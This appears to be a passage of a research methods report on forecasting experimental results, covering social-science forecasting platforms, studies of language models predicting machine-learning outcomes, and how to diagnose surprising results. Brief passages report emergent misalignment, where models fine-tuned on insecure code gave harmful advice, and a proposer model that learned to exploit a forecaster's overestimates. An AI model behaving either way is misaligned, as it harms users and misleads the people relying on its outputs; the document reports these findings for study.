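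| Feature of the survey | Average forecast with the first version | Average forecast with the second version |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the effect used as an example | 0.16 (example of 0.1) | 0.17 (example of 0.3) |
| Units | 0.16 (natural units, such as percentages) | 0.17 (standard deviations) |
| Way of answering | 0.16 (typing a number) | 0.17 (moving a slider) |
| Range of the slider | 0.12 (−0.5 to 0.5) | 0.21 (−1 to 1) |

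Only the range of the slider made a clear difference. Forecasts were 75% higher with the wider slider, a larger change than many treatments produce. The narrow slider wasn't cutting off high answers, since only one person chose its maximum. People may have taken the range as a hint about which effects were plausible, or their answers may have moved closer to the numbers they saw.

In the key-pressing experiment, the slider's range contained a hint about the results. It ran from 1,000 to 2,500 points because DellaVigna and Pope had told their assistant to place the ends at multiples of 500, at least 200 points away from every result. An expert who guessed this rule could have inferred that no treatment scored below 1,200 or above 2,300. Setting the range before the experiment avoids giving such a hint.

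The three experiments had no results yet, so the pilot shows what changes forecasts but not what makes them more accurate. It also suggests that 15 to 30 forecasters are enough for a precise average. For the question about HIV testing, forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.18, so the average of 20 would have a standard error of 0.04. Such an average is a precise estimate of what people believe, but adding forecasters would not correct a mistake that they all make.

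Larger rewards don't necessarily improve forecasts either. DellaVigna and Pope entered one group of online workers in a lottery in which five would win up to $100 for accuracy. They then offered another group up to $5 each, guaranteed, and urged them to think hard, but the second group was no more accurate.

### One hundred projects

In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed all 100 projects posted on the platform from 2020 to 2024, with 53,298 forecasts from more than 4,700 people. They had results for 66 of the projects. They also asked people to predict the paper's findings in a survey, *Forecasting the SSPP Research Results*, where they reported that about 34,000 forecasts had results.

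On average, forecasters overestimated the effects of treatments. But treatments with higher average forecasts usually had larger effects.

Overestimating an effect can lead researchers to recruit too few people to detect it reliably. Suppose a team expects an effect of 0.16 standard deviations and recruits enough people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the true effect is 0.12, the chance falls to about 56%. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so the team would have needed about 1.8 times as many people for an 80% chance. DellaVigna and Vivalt therefore recommend shrinking forecasts towards a more realistic value and giving more weight to people who have been accurate before.

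They found that academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but that expertise in a study's field gave no advantage. The key-pressing experiment had a similar result, and together the two findings are fairly strong evidence that specialist knowledge adds little to forecasts of this kind of study. Specialists may know more about why an effect occurs without knowing how large it will be in a new setting.

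Forecasters who said they were more confident tended to be less accurate. Vivalt (2025) attributes this to a group of overconfident forecasters, whom the platform could identify because it tracks people across studies. In the key-pressing experiment, by contrast, students and online workers who expected more of their forecasts to fall within 100 points of the result made smaller errors, though the relationship was weak for experts. A laboratory therefore can't treat confidence as a sign of accuracy until it has checked in its own records whether more confident forecasts are more accurate.

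People who forecast one study well also tended to forecast others well. DellaVigna and Vivalt identified a group of "superforecasters" who did so consistently, though predicting results is a different task from choosing what to study.

The paid panel was more accurate than other users, but repeat forecasters in general were not, which suggests that making many forecasts isn't enough to improve. The panel's advantage may come from practice, but its members also applied for their places and are paid, so they may have been better from the start or taken more care. These forecasters also don't go through the whole exercise, since answering a survey doesn't require them to review the result and work out why they were wrong.

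### Experts against simple rules

DellaVigna and Pope compared their experts with random guesses, a weak baseline. If a treatment scores 1,850 points, random guesses between 1,500 and 2,200 miss by 175 points on average, while someone who always guesses the middle of that range is exactly right.

Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, compared behavioural scientists' forecasts with harder baselines. These included simple linear models, a rule that attempts to change behaviour have no effect, and a rule that all published psychology research is false. The scientists consistently predicted no better than these baselines, and often worse. They overestimated how well interventions work, how strongly psychological phenomena affect people, and how often published findings replicate.

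Forecasts can be informative even when they miss by more than a prediction of no effect would. If a researcher predicted drops three times as large as the actual ones for the sycophancy mixes, the predictions would correlate perfectly with the results but miss by 17 points on average. A prediction of no effect would miss by only about 9 points, but it would be useless for choosing between the mixes.

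Bowen also describes the scientists' predictions as noisy. Averaging several people's forecasts reduces noise but does not correct the tendency to overestimate effects. An average can therefore be more accurate than nearly every person who contributed to it and still be less accurate than a prediction of "no effect". A researcher practising alone has both problems, and needs a baseline to detect the overestimation.

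People may overestimate an intervention's effect even when they have evidence against it. *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* (2023) asked people to forecast the results of a field trial that used communications technology to make politicians more responsive. Some of them learned beforehand that a pilot study had found no effect, but their forecasts of the full trial were still unrealistically optimistic.

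Some optimism after a failed pilot is reasonable, because a small pilot can easily miss a real effect and researchers may fix problems before the full trial. But an average forecast that is still far too high suggests people gave the pilot too little weight. A machine-learning researcher could make the same mistake by seeing no improvement in a small test run and assuming the full run will be different, without being able to say why.

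The trial's forecasters separately predicted how many people would comply with the treatment and how much it would affect everyone assigned to it, including those who didn't comply. If only 20% of people use a service and it changes the outcome by 10 points for them, the average effect on everyone is 2 points. It is easy to picture a typical user, forget the other 80%, and forecast far too large an effect.

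### Which studies people forecast

Researchers decide whether to post a study on the platform, so the 100 projects are not a random sample. Some come through institutions. The *Journal of Development Economics* encourages authors to post studies that it has accepted before the results exist, and the Russell Sage and Alfred P. Sloan foundations invite their grantees to post theirs. In 2024 the platform also offered prizes of up to $10,000 for outstanding use of forecasts.

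This selection could make forecasters look better or worse than they would on ordinary research. Researchers have little reason to ask about a result that everyone can guess, so the posted studies are harder to predict than average. But a third of the projects had no results when DellaVigna and Vivalt analysed them. If teams whose treatments failed were slower to report, forecasters overestimated effects by more than the analysis measured.

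The researchers who post a study also choose its "key questions", usually those they think matter most. Evans and colleagues warn that both those who request forecasts and those who make them may have strategic motives. For instance, a researcher who hopes to publish a surprising result benefits if the forecasts are wrong. A laboratory could avoid most of this problem by forecasting every experiment or a random sample.

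### Defaults a researcher can borrow

Suppose the sycophancy team wants five colleagues' forecasts for a fourth data mix, D. Like DellaVigna and Pope's survey, the team's should begin with a few known results, in this case the rates for the untreated model and for mixes A, B and C. It should then ask for D's rate on the 500 prompts as a percentage, since standardized units showed no advantage in the pilot.

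Colleagues can type their forecasts. In the pilot, typed forecasts had the same average as slider forecasts but were more spread out. A team that prefers a slider can run it from 0% to 100% for every experiment, so that its range doesn't hint at the result. Five forecasters should be enough for a decision about an overnight run, given how much averaging five experts' forecasts improved accuracy in the key-pressing experiment. A team that wants to claim in a paper that a result contradicts expectations should ask 15 to 30.

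Suppose the five colleagues answer 20%, 22%, 24%, 28% and 31%. Their average is 25%, a drop of 15 points. The team's twelve previous mixes lowered the rate by about 10 points on average, so the colleagues may be too hopeful about D. Moving their forecast halfway towards the usual drop gives 12.6 points, or a rate of about 27%. The team should record both 25% and 27% to find out whether the adjustment helps.

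Shrinking forecasts halfway is only a starting guess. Once the team has scored a few dozen forecasts, it can regress past results on past forecasts to estimate how much shrinking would have worked best. It can also then give more weight to colleagues with better records, regardless of seniority. If the team offers a reward, a payment based only on each person's own error is safer than a prize for the winner.

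## How accurately researchers and language models predict machine-learning experiments

Most of those forecasters predicted how people would behave. Far fewer people have made scored forecasts of machine-learning experiments, and most of the recent evidence is about forecasts made by language models. A trainee can still compare their own record with the published scores, provided they know what the forecasters in each study had to predict.

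*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether experts and language models could predict which of two research ideas would work better. Language models forecast numerical scores in two studies from October 2026, *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* and the prediction test by Jaffe and Sherburn. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested experts and models with questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology.

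The last column of the table estimates what a forecaster could score without any insight. Most of its figures were calculated from the studies' published numbers rather than reported in the studies.

| Study | What they predicted | Forecaster | Score | Score without insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | The better of two ideas, 45 pairs | Majority of five experts | 48.9% right | 50% |
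| | | Best expert on each topic | 60.0% right | About 69% |
| | | Fine-tuned language model | 64.4% right | 25% to 50% |
| *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* | Whether a change helps or hurts, 269 changes | Best of five language models | 82% right | At most 57% |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | The next score in a series, 1,173 experiments | Best language models | Error of about 0.41 | Error of 0.56 |
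| Sehwag and colleagues | Results in natural science, 405 questions | Experts | About 20% right | 10% to 13% |
| | | Fifteen language models | 14% to 26% right | 10% to 13% |

### Choosing between two ideas

Wen and colleagues took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a language model (getting it to answer requests it should refuse). Each pair came from a single paper that had compared the two methods on at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the method that did better on more of them. Forecasters predicted the winner from descriptions of both methods, with dates and results removed.

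To compare the system with people, the team sampled 45 pairs from five topics in language processing, including alignment, reasoning and agents. It recruited 25 researchers, five for each topic, who had written 18.6 papers on average. Of these researchers, 68% had published on their assigned topic. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair, and the majority answer among the five was right for 22 of the 45 pairs.

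Guessing would do about as well, but 45 pairs are too few to rule out some skill. If the majority were right 60% of the time on such questions, it would still get 22 or fewer right about 9% of the time. The experts also didn't agree with each other much. On average, 75% of individual answers matched the majority, and 69% would be expected to match if everyone had guessed. That figure is well above half because a majority of five always includes at least three people.

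Wen and colleagues call the 60.0% accuracy of the best expert on each topic a ceiling for human performance. But they picked those experts using the same pairs they scored them on, and with only 6 to 12 pairs per topic, someone will usually do well by luck. If all 25 experts had guessed independently, the best guesser on each topic would have been right about 69% of the time. The 60% is therefore no evidence that some experts predict well, and it isn't a useful target for trainees.

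The language model in the comparison was GPT-4.1, which the team had fine-tuned on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and supplied with summaries of related papers. It got 29 of the 45 pairs right, seven more than the experts. A lead that large would arise by chance about one time in eight, if their answers were independent. The system's 77% accuracy on the full test set of 1,585 pairs is stronger evidence for it, but there was no human comparison on that set.

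The study's introduction calls the 45 pairs a challenging subset, but its description of the sampling mentions only their topics. The system scored lower on these pairs, which suggests that they were harder than average, so the experts might have done better on typical pairs.

The team also scored models more strictly than people. They asked each model about every pair twice, swapping the order of the two ideas, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would score only 25%. Wen and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's score of about 52% before fine-tuning as no better than guessing, but under this rule it may reflect some skill.

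Fine-tuning raised that score by 25 points, so the results of past comparisons contain patterns that help to predict later ones. This doesn't show whether people can learn the same patterns from feedback. A person spending nine minutes on each pair would need about 900 hours to work through 6,000 pairs. GPT-4.1 learned nothing useful when the team trained it on its own written explanations of correct predictions, perhaps because the reasoning in them was poor.

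A trainee who practises on published pairs of ideas can at least check for known biases. The experts were often misled when the more mathematically complex idea was the worse one. The fine-tuned system was less prone to this error, but surface features still affected its accuracy. Wen and colleagues tested 289 such features, including how specialized an idea was. On average, the system was right 81% of the time when the feature was more prominent in the winning idea and 69% of the time when it wasn't.

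The system might also have benefited from something specific to published papers, so the team tested it on unpublished ideas for prompting language models. Other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea. The system correctly predicted whether an idea would beat its baseline in 21 of 33 cases, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, and always predicting the more common outcome would also have scored above 50%. The result is encouraging but weak evidence that the system's skill extends to new ideas.

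A researcher whose true accuracy on pairs is 77% needs to predict about 25 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of showing that they do better than guessing. With a true accuracy of 60%, they need about 200.

### Forecasting the size of a change

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* used small tasks from past data-science competitions, such as predicting taxi fares and identifying dog breeds. Three language models proposed and implemented 288 changes to working solutions. The team then gave five models the code, its current score and the exact change, and asked them to predict the new score. After the team excluded failed runs and missing predictions, 269 changes remained.

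The last column of the next table is the published R² divided by the published slope. The study doesn't report it.

| Model | Right direction | R² | Slope of predictions on results | Slope of results on predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
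| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

When Opus 5.5 forecast an improvement of 2 standard deviations, the actual improvement averaged about 1.6, so its forecasts were too large on average. The same is true of the other four models. The team interprets the published slopes of forecast against actual improvement as evidence of underestimation because they are below 1, but such slopes are below 1 even for calibrated forecasters.

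Exaggeration still accounted for little of the error. If the average forecast was about right, shrinking all of Opus 5.5's forecasts by a fifth would have reduced its squared error by only about 5%. Most of the remaining error came from not knowing which changes would work, or from noise.

The 82% for direction needs a baseline too. The team wanted failures as well as successes, so it asked for half of the ideas to be reasonable-looking proposals that would make the score worse. Based on the success rates for each model, about 43% of the ideas improved the score, so always answering "worse" would have been right at most 57% of the time.

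Those deliberately weak ideas may have made the direction easier to predict than it would be in a laboratory, where people mostly test changes they expect to help. When the models tried to improve a score, Fable 5.1 succeeded 88% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 62% and Kimi K3 52%. A researcher's own ideas are probably more like these attempts, and a useful forecast has to identify which of them will fail.

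A forecaster can get some questions right by reading the data description closely, without any general sense of which methods work. In one task, the aim was to predict whether someone who had asked strangers for a free pizza would get one. A proposed change added a data column showing whether the giver's username was known, which is a strong clue that somebody gave the pizza. Opus 5.5 forecast an improvement of 2.96 standard deviations and the actual figure was 2.75, while Kimi K3 forecast a slight decline.

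In the dog-breed task, GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold increase in regularization, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting its training examples too closely. GPT-6 Astra predicted that the change would worsen the score, and Opus 5.5 predicted a decline of 1.29 standard deviations, but the score improved by 1.00 standard deviation.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the task. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.94 for changes to a toxic-comment detector but only 0.39 for the dog-breed task. GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on another. A trainee who learns to predict one kind of experiment well will probably have to relearn some of the skill for the next kind.

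More information and time helped the strongest models. Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest, and its forecasts were better when it saw the code for a change as well as the description. The description was usually enough to determine the result, though. When two models separately implemented the same 66 ideas, 58 gave results within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. The exceptions included vague ideas, such as one that didn't specify which extra data to use, so the two models in effect ran different experiments.

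The study didn't compare the models with people, but the team released its dataset. Researchers could forecast 50 of the changes from the same information and compare their results with the five models' on those 50. The standard error of their accuracy on direction would be five to seven percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a score like Opus 5.5's from guessing but too large to distinguish it from Fable 5.1's.

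### Forecasting the next result in a project

Researchers usually forecast an experiment after seeing the results of several related ones, and Jaffe and Sherburn's test comes closer to this. They took 1,173 experiments from 120 attempts at four research tasks, some made by human experts and some by language models. Forecasters read the description of an experiment, along with the earlier experiments in the same attempt and their scores, and predicted its score.

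The error is the difference between the forecast and actual scores, divided by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the attempt. For example, if the first three experiments scored 0.70, 0.74 and 0.72, the average change is 0.03. If a researcher then forecasts 0.75 for the fourth and it scores 0.73, the error is 0.02 ÷ 0.03, or 0.67. A forecast of 0.72, repeating the last score, would have an error of 0.33. Errors above 2 count as 2, to limit the effect of a few wild forecasts on the average.

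Over the whole set, predicting the last score again gave an average error of 0.608, and predicting the best score so far gave 0.561. Jaffe and Sherburn put the noise floor at 0.211 or more. They report that models have closed half the gap between the last-score baseline and this floor, which implies an error of about 0.41. With that error, the models have closed about 43% of the gap between the best-score baseline and the floor.

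The average error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. Extending the trend, Jaffe and Sherburn project that models will close 90% of the gap around October 2030. They assume that errors will keep falling towards 0.211, but the real floor is probably higher, because their repeats varied the training seeds and the scoring but not the way a programmer implemented the same description.

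No people made forecasts in this test, so it can't show whether experts would do better or worse. A researcher can easily calculate the same error for their own project, but the numbers are only roughly comparable because some projects have more erratic results than others. Comparing the forecasts with both baselines on the same project is more informative.

A forecaster that was accurate on past experiments can also become less accurate as new experiments differ from them. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, one model learned to propose changes to how language models are trained, and its reward depended on another model's forecasts of how much each change would help. The forecasting model could consult records of 100 real experiments. When those records were not updated, its rankings of new proposals eventually became worse than random, as the proposals became less similar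 to the recorded experiments.

This happened partly because the first model learned to make proposals whose benefits the forecaster overestimated. The team largely prevented the decline by periodically running the proposals with the highest forecasts and adding the real results to the records. A laboratory that chooses experiments by forecast should expect a milder version of this problem, because many of its highest-ranked ideas will be overrated. It will run those ideas, so it can correct the forecasts if it records the results.

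### Knowing which results are predictable

A forecaster who is usually wrong can still be useful if they know when they are likely to be right. The best evidence that experts can know this comes from natural science. Sehwag and colleagues wrote 405 questions about experiments published after March 2025. They recruited a separate group of experts, about three quarters of whom had doctorates, to answer questions in their own areas.

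About 40% of the questions were multiple choice with three or four options, and the rest asked for a written answer or a number. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions alone would therefore get about 10% to 13% of the whole set right. The experts got about 20% right overall, with 26% in physics, 23% in biology and 9% in chemistry.

They also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible. Their overall accuracy was only 20%, so if they were right at least 5% of the time at every other rating, no more than about a fifth of the questions can have had the top rating.

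Sehwag and colleagues call this strong calibration, but the ratings were not probabilities. In this report's terms, the experts showed good discrimination between questions they could answer and questions they couldn't. Language models showed no such discrimination, scoring about 20% whether they rated a result as predictable or not. They did better on questions the experts had rated feasible, so a team could ask an experienced colleague which results are predictable before deciding how far to trust a model's forecasts.

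The experts' overall score may understate what specialists can do. Sehwag and colleagues say they matched people closely to subfields, but they list zoology among the expertise of those who answered the questions on quantum and atomic physics. Question format also affects accuracy. Models did best on multiple choice and worst on numerical questions, and they did worse on the same multiple-choice questions when the team removed the options. A trainee should therefore keep separate scores for choosing between options and for estimating quantities.

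It isn't clear that machine-learning researchers can recognize predictable questions equally well. Wen and colleagues report only whether the experts chose the right idea, and on the social science platform, more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. Researchers can test themselves by checking whether their errors are smaller when their intervals are narrower.

### Two results that surprised people

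Expert forecasts sometimes fail badly. Two well-known recent examples show how forecasts can go wrong when a question is new. They can't show how often forecasts fail, since people talk about them because the results were so unexpected.

In the first study, a team fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting a hitman to someone fed up with her husband. The team called this emergent misalignment. Before releasing the work, they showed other researchers a long list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results very surprising.

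Mixing real results with invented ones was a good design, because nobody could adjust their answers to fit what had happened. But ratings of surprise are hard to score, because someone who finds a result "very surprising" might have given it a 1% chance or a 20% chance. The supplementary information for *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the published paper, doesn't include the survey's questions, sample or answers. The team writes there only that, to their knowledge, nobody had predicted this type of behaviour, and that machine-learning researchers have generally considered the results surprising.

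Hardly anyone had been asked to predict the main finding, so the fact that nobody did is weak evidence about anyone's judgment. A researcher forecasting this experiment would naturally have predicted how often the model would write insecure code. They could have been right about that and still missed the main finding because they hadn't asked about the model's other behaviour.

A small pilot might not have helped, because the effect was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o and almost absent in GPT-4o-mini. Someone who had tried the cheapest model first could reasonably have predicted no effect in the larger ones.

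In early 2025 METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. They worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools. Everyone who made a forecast expected the tools to save time, but tasks took longer when the developers could use them.

| Forecaster | Forecast change in time per task | Distance from the result (19% longer) |
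|---|---|---|
| The developers, before starting | 24% shorter | 43 points |
| Machine-learning experts | 38% shorter | 57 points |
| Economists | 39% shorter | 58 points |
| "No change" | 0% | 19 points |

The 95% interval for the result ran from 2% to 39% longer, so noise doesn't explain the gap. The people who were going to do the work made closer predictions than the outside experts, but predicting "no change" would have been closer than any of them.

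Doing the work didn't correct the developers' beliefs either. After the trial, they estimated that the tools had saved them 20% of their time. They did each task only once, with or without the tools, so they couldn't compare times for the same task. A researcher who judges a new method by how well a project seems to be going could make the same mistake, and would need a measured comparison to discover it.

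In February 2026, METR reported that newer data suggest that AI tools save developers time. It considers the size of the effect uncertain, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do some of their tasks without AI, which left those tasks out of the comparison. The original forecasts were still wrong, because they were about the tools of early 2025.

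## Learning from misses and surprises

When a result contradicts a forecast, the cause may be chance, a fault in the experiment or a mistaken belief. It makes sense to consider them in that order, because estimating the noise takes minutes and checking the code takes hours. Testing a new theory can take weeks, which would be wasted if a bug had caused the result.

Biologists seem to be similarly cautious. Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004), in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, analysed 12 meetings at three molecular biology laboratories, where scientists discussed 417 results. Of these, 223 contradicted the scientists' predictions. The scientists first blamed the method for 196 of the 223, citing for instance a wrong incubation temperature. They followed up 154 of the surprises and got the same result again in 84. They offered a theoretical explanation for 51 of the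 84 and still blamed the method for the other 33.

Fugelsang and colleagues attribute this caution to the scientists' knowledge of how often methods go wrong. The study can't show which explanations were right. But the scientists may have been too quick to blame the method, since more than half of the surprises they followed up happened again. Expected results usually just led to the next planned experiment.

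### Comparing the gap with the noise

Noise alone could explain the 6-point miss for mix A, but it probably doesn't, because the researcher was also quite unsure of the mix's average rate. The standard deviation was 3.6 points for the noise and about 6.9 for the researcher's uncertainty about the average. If both follow normal curves, the share of the gap to attribute to the mix itself is

6.9² ÷ (6.9² + 3.6²) = 0.79.

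The researcher's new estimate of mix A's average rate should be 25 + 0.79 × 6, or about 30%. They don't need a new theory, because the result fell inside the 80% interval.

A result that seems too large to be noise can still be a fluke, especially if few changes of that kind work. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) calculates this risk for companies that test changes to their websites. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes really help and the tests detect 80 of them. If 2.5% of the 900 useless changes, or about 22, also pass by luck, 22% of the apparent successes are false. If the tests are too small and detect only 20 of the real improvements, the share rises to 53%.

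Their main example is a web page that seemed to raise sales or sign-ups by 337%, based on 12 successes among 75 visitors compared with 3 among 82. They had worked on tens of thousands of tests between them and had never seen an improvement close to that size. Even assuming that a third of such changes work, they put the chance of a false positive at 63%, and they recommend repeating any surprising result.

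A surprisingly large effect will probably look smaller when the experiment is repeated, even if it is real, because extreme results tend to be partly due to luck. Suppose a new data mix lowers the rate of agreement by 30 points in one run. The nine earlier mixes lowered it by 10.7 points on average, and real differences between mixes accounted for about 69% of the variance in their results. The best forecast for a second run is therefore 10.7 + 0.69 × (30 − 10.7), or about 24 points, so a result of 24 would not need an explanation.

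### Estimating the chance of a bug

Now suppose the team expects another mix, E, to lower the rate from 40%, but it rises to 55%. Before the run, the researcher thought there was a 10% chance of a bug serious enough to distort the result. A rise this large has a 20% chance of happening if there is such a bug, for instance one that swaps good and bad training examples, but only a 2% chance if there isn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a bug is now

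(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.020 ÷ 0.038 = 53%.

The answer depends heavily on the 2%. If a sharp rise had a 10% chance without a bug, the chance of a bug would be only 18%. A written forecast gives the chance of a sharp rise without a bug. Someone who estimates it after seeing the result will probably set it too high because of hindsight bias, and so be too slow to suspect a bug.

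The best source for the 10% is the team's own record of how often it has had to correct a result, and published figures are a poor substitute. *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (2019) found errors or inconsistencies in 22 of 49 papers on predicting software defects, but a paper can contain many experiments, so this is not the error rate per experiment. Many bugs also have no visible effect. *The challenge of reproducible ML* (2021) compared results with and without each of 18 known bugs, usually across 50 runs of each version, and only one bug made a statistically significant difference. That bug was in code unrelated to the model being tested, and 18 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about one false positive by chance.

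### When to rerun and when to reinterpret

Running the same code with a new seed can rule out bad luck, but it will usually repeat a bug. To look for a bug, a colleague can rewrite the training and test code without consulting the original. Suppose that rerunning the original code would show another rise 85% of the time if the rise is real, and 90% of the time if a bug caused it. A second rise would then do little to distinguish the two explanations. If the colleague's code is correct, a rise there would be better evidence that the effect is real, because the original bug could not have caused it.

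| Check on mix E | Chance of a bug in the first run if the rate rises again | Chance of a bug in the first run if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Same code, new seed | 54% | 43% |
| Independent code | 3% | 88% |

The new seed barely changes the 53% estimate that a bug caused the result, while the independent code shows almost conclusively whether there is one. If rewriting the code takes a day and exploring why mix E backfired would take ten, skipping the check wastes an average of 5.3 days. Checking first is worthwhile whenever the chance of a bug, multiplied by the time a false lead would waste, exceeds the time a reliable check takes.

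Researchers can also try the method on a problem with a known answer. Several papers reported that language models got better at reasoning when trained with random rewards, which shouldn't teach them anything. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested GRPO, a training algorithm used for reasoning models, on a choice between two equally good actions. The training pushed the model towards whichever action it already favoured, so some of the surprising gains may have come from strengthening what the models already tended to do.

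Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including some that used random rewards or none from outside the model. Most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than official or standardized tests had found. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the untrained one did when measured properly. Comparing the untrained model's score with a published figure would have revealed the discrepancy before anyone had to explain the gains.

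### Checking the results that came out as expected

A bug is much less likely when the result matches the forecast, but many more results match than miss. Suppose the team runs 100 experiments like mix E. Each has an 80% chance of a result close to the forecast if it has no bug, and a 30% chance if it has one.

| Result | Runs with a bug | Runs without a bug | Chance of a bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate rises sharply | 2 | 1.8 | 53% |
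| Rate falls about as predicted | 3 | 72 | 4% |
| Anything else | 5 | 16.2 | 24% |

If the team investigates only the sharp rises, it will miss eight of the ten bugs, including three that seem to confirm its forecasts.

Bugs of this kind misled several teams working on mathematical reasoning. The standard way to train a reasoning model is to have it imitate worked solutions and then use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. Newer methods blend the two stages, and many papers reported that blending worked better. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) found that bugs in shared software had weakened the imitation-only models that several of these papers used for comparison. When training split each batch of examples into parts to save memory, the main bug made the software silently discard all but the first part.

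Fixing both bugs raised the imitation-only model's average score from 48.3 to 54.0, close to the 53.8 that Limozin and colleagues got with separate software. With correct code, the standard two-stage method averaged 57.0 on mathematics tests, above the best blended method's 53.2. The blended methods ran on software without the main bug, so the bug lowered only the standard method's scores. Repeating the runs with new random seeds would not have exposed it, because the faulty score varied by less than a point across three runs. *When Good and Reproducible Results are a Giant with Feet of Clay* (Papi and colleagues, 2024) similarly reports three bugs in widely used speech-processing code that still gave good, reproducible results.

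A full independent check of every run would take too long. If an expected result has a 4% chance of containing a bug, and a false lead wastes ten days, the result justifies about 0.4 days of checking, or roughly three hours. Every run gets short checks, and the team can also pick one in ten expected results at random for an independent rewrite. Results that many later experiments will build on deserve more checking, because a mistake in them would waste far more than ten days.

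Rechecking expected results along with surprising ones can change the conclusions about both. In their first analysis, the maze team identified four influences on whether the mouse took the cheese. One worked in the opposite direction from what they expected, which they wrote confused them. Another was the straight-line distance between the cheese and the decision square, which Turner had proposed testing before the project began. In a later analysis, Peli and Alex dismissed the confusing effect as a statistical artefact, but they also found only weak evidence for the effect of straight-line distance. If they had rechecked only the surprising result, they would have stayed too confident in the expected one.

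### Finding the belief that was wrong

Once noise and bugs seem unlikely, the researcher can use the written reasons for the prediction to look for a mistaken belief. For mix A, the 4-point adjustment for examples of polite correction accounts for most of the 6-point miss, so the belief behind that adjustment is the most likely to be wrong. One result isn't enough to show that it is wrong, but the researcher can predict what will happen if the team removes those examples from the mix.

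A replacement belief should also make a prediction that the old one didn't. The maze team came to suspect that the cheese vector affected whether the network could detect cheese in a particular place, not how strongly it sought cheese. If so, a vector from one maze should work in another only when the cheese is in about the same position. The team tested this and the prediction held, with the vector often working even when the cheese was up to two squares away.

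Researchers can easily dismiss a miss as an exception. The same team expected the mouse to have two goals, the cheese and the top-right corner. When it stopped well short of the corner in some mazes, they treated those mazes as exceptions. They later decided this was a mistake and the mouse had other goals too. Keeping a list of exceptions would make such a pattern easier to notice.

Correct predictions can also rest on mistaken beliefs. Suppose a researcher predicts that a training mix will cut agreement with false claims to 25% because it "teaches the model to check claims". The rate comes out at 26%, but agreement with true claims has also fallen by 20 points, so the model has probably just learned to disagree. If the researcher uses the same reasoning to predict how the model will handle true claims next time, the prediction will be wrong. Comparing the written reason with the other measurements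 takes a few minutes, but it is only possible if the researcher recorded the reason along with the number.

### Reading a batch of predictions

A researcher can't spot a habit from a single review, so it helps to look back over at least 30 predictions at once. The most useful figure is the average signed error, which shows whether the forecasts were too high or too low on average. In this invented record of 36 forecasts, a positive error means the researcher predicted too large a drop. Within each type, individual errors have a standard deviation of 6 points, and every 80% interval is 16 points wide.

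| Type of change | Forecasts | Average predicted drop minus actual drop | Standard error | Results inside the 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data mix | 16 | +5.0 points | 1.5 | 10 (63%) |
| Prompt wording | 12 | +0.5 points | 1.7 | 10 (83%) |
| Training settings | 8 | +1.0 points | 2.1 | 7 (88%) |
| All | 36 | +2.6 points | 1.1 | 27 (75%) |

The overall coverage of 75% is close enough to 80% for the difference to be chance, but the predictions for data mixes are biased, with an average error more than three standard errors from zero. This bias also explains their low coverage. Given the spread of the errors, an interval 16 points wide would contain about 82% of results if it were centred correctly, but only 68% with a 5-point bias. The researcher should therefore shift the intervals for data mixes rather than widen them.

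If coverage is still low after correcting the bias, the researcher can divide the size of each remaining error by half the width of its interval and sort the ratios from smallest to largest. With 36 forecasts, multiplying every width by the 29th ratio would have made the intervals cover about 80% of the results.

It is best to choose the types of question before looking at the errors. Someone who sorts an unbiased record of predictions into ten types has about a 40% chance of finding at least one that looks biased at the 5% level. Predictions about a single project also tend to miss in the same direction, so standard errors calculated as if they were independent are too small.

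### Correcting a bias without overcorrecting

Correcting each forecast by the full amount of the last error makes an unbiased forecaster less accurate. Each new error then combines two independent errors, which doubles the average squared error. Correcting by the average of the last three errors still makes the average squared error a third higher than with no correction.

A safer correction is only part of the average error, and the part grows with the record:

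correction = average error × *n* ÷ (*n* + *k*),

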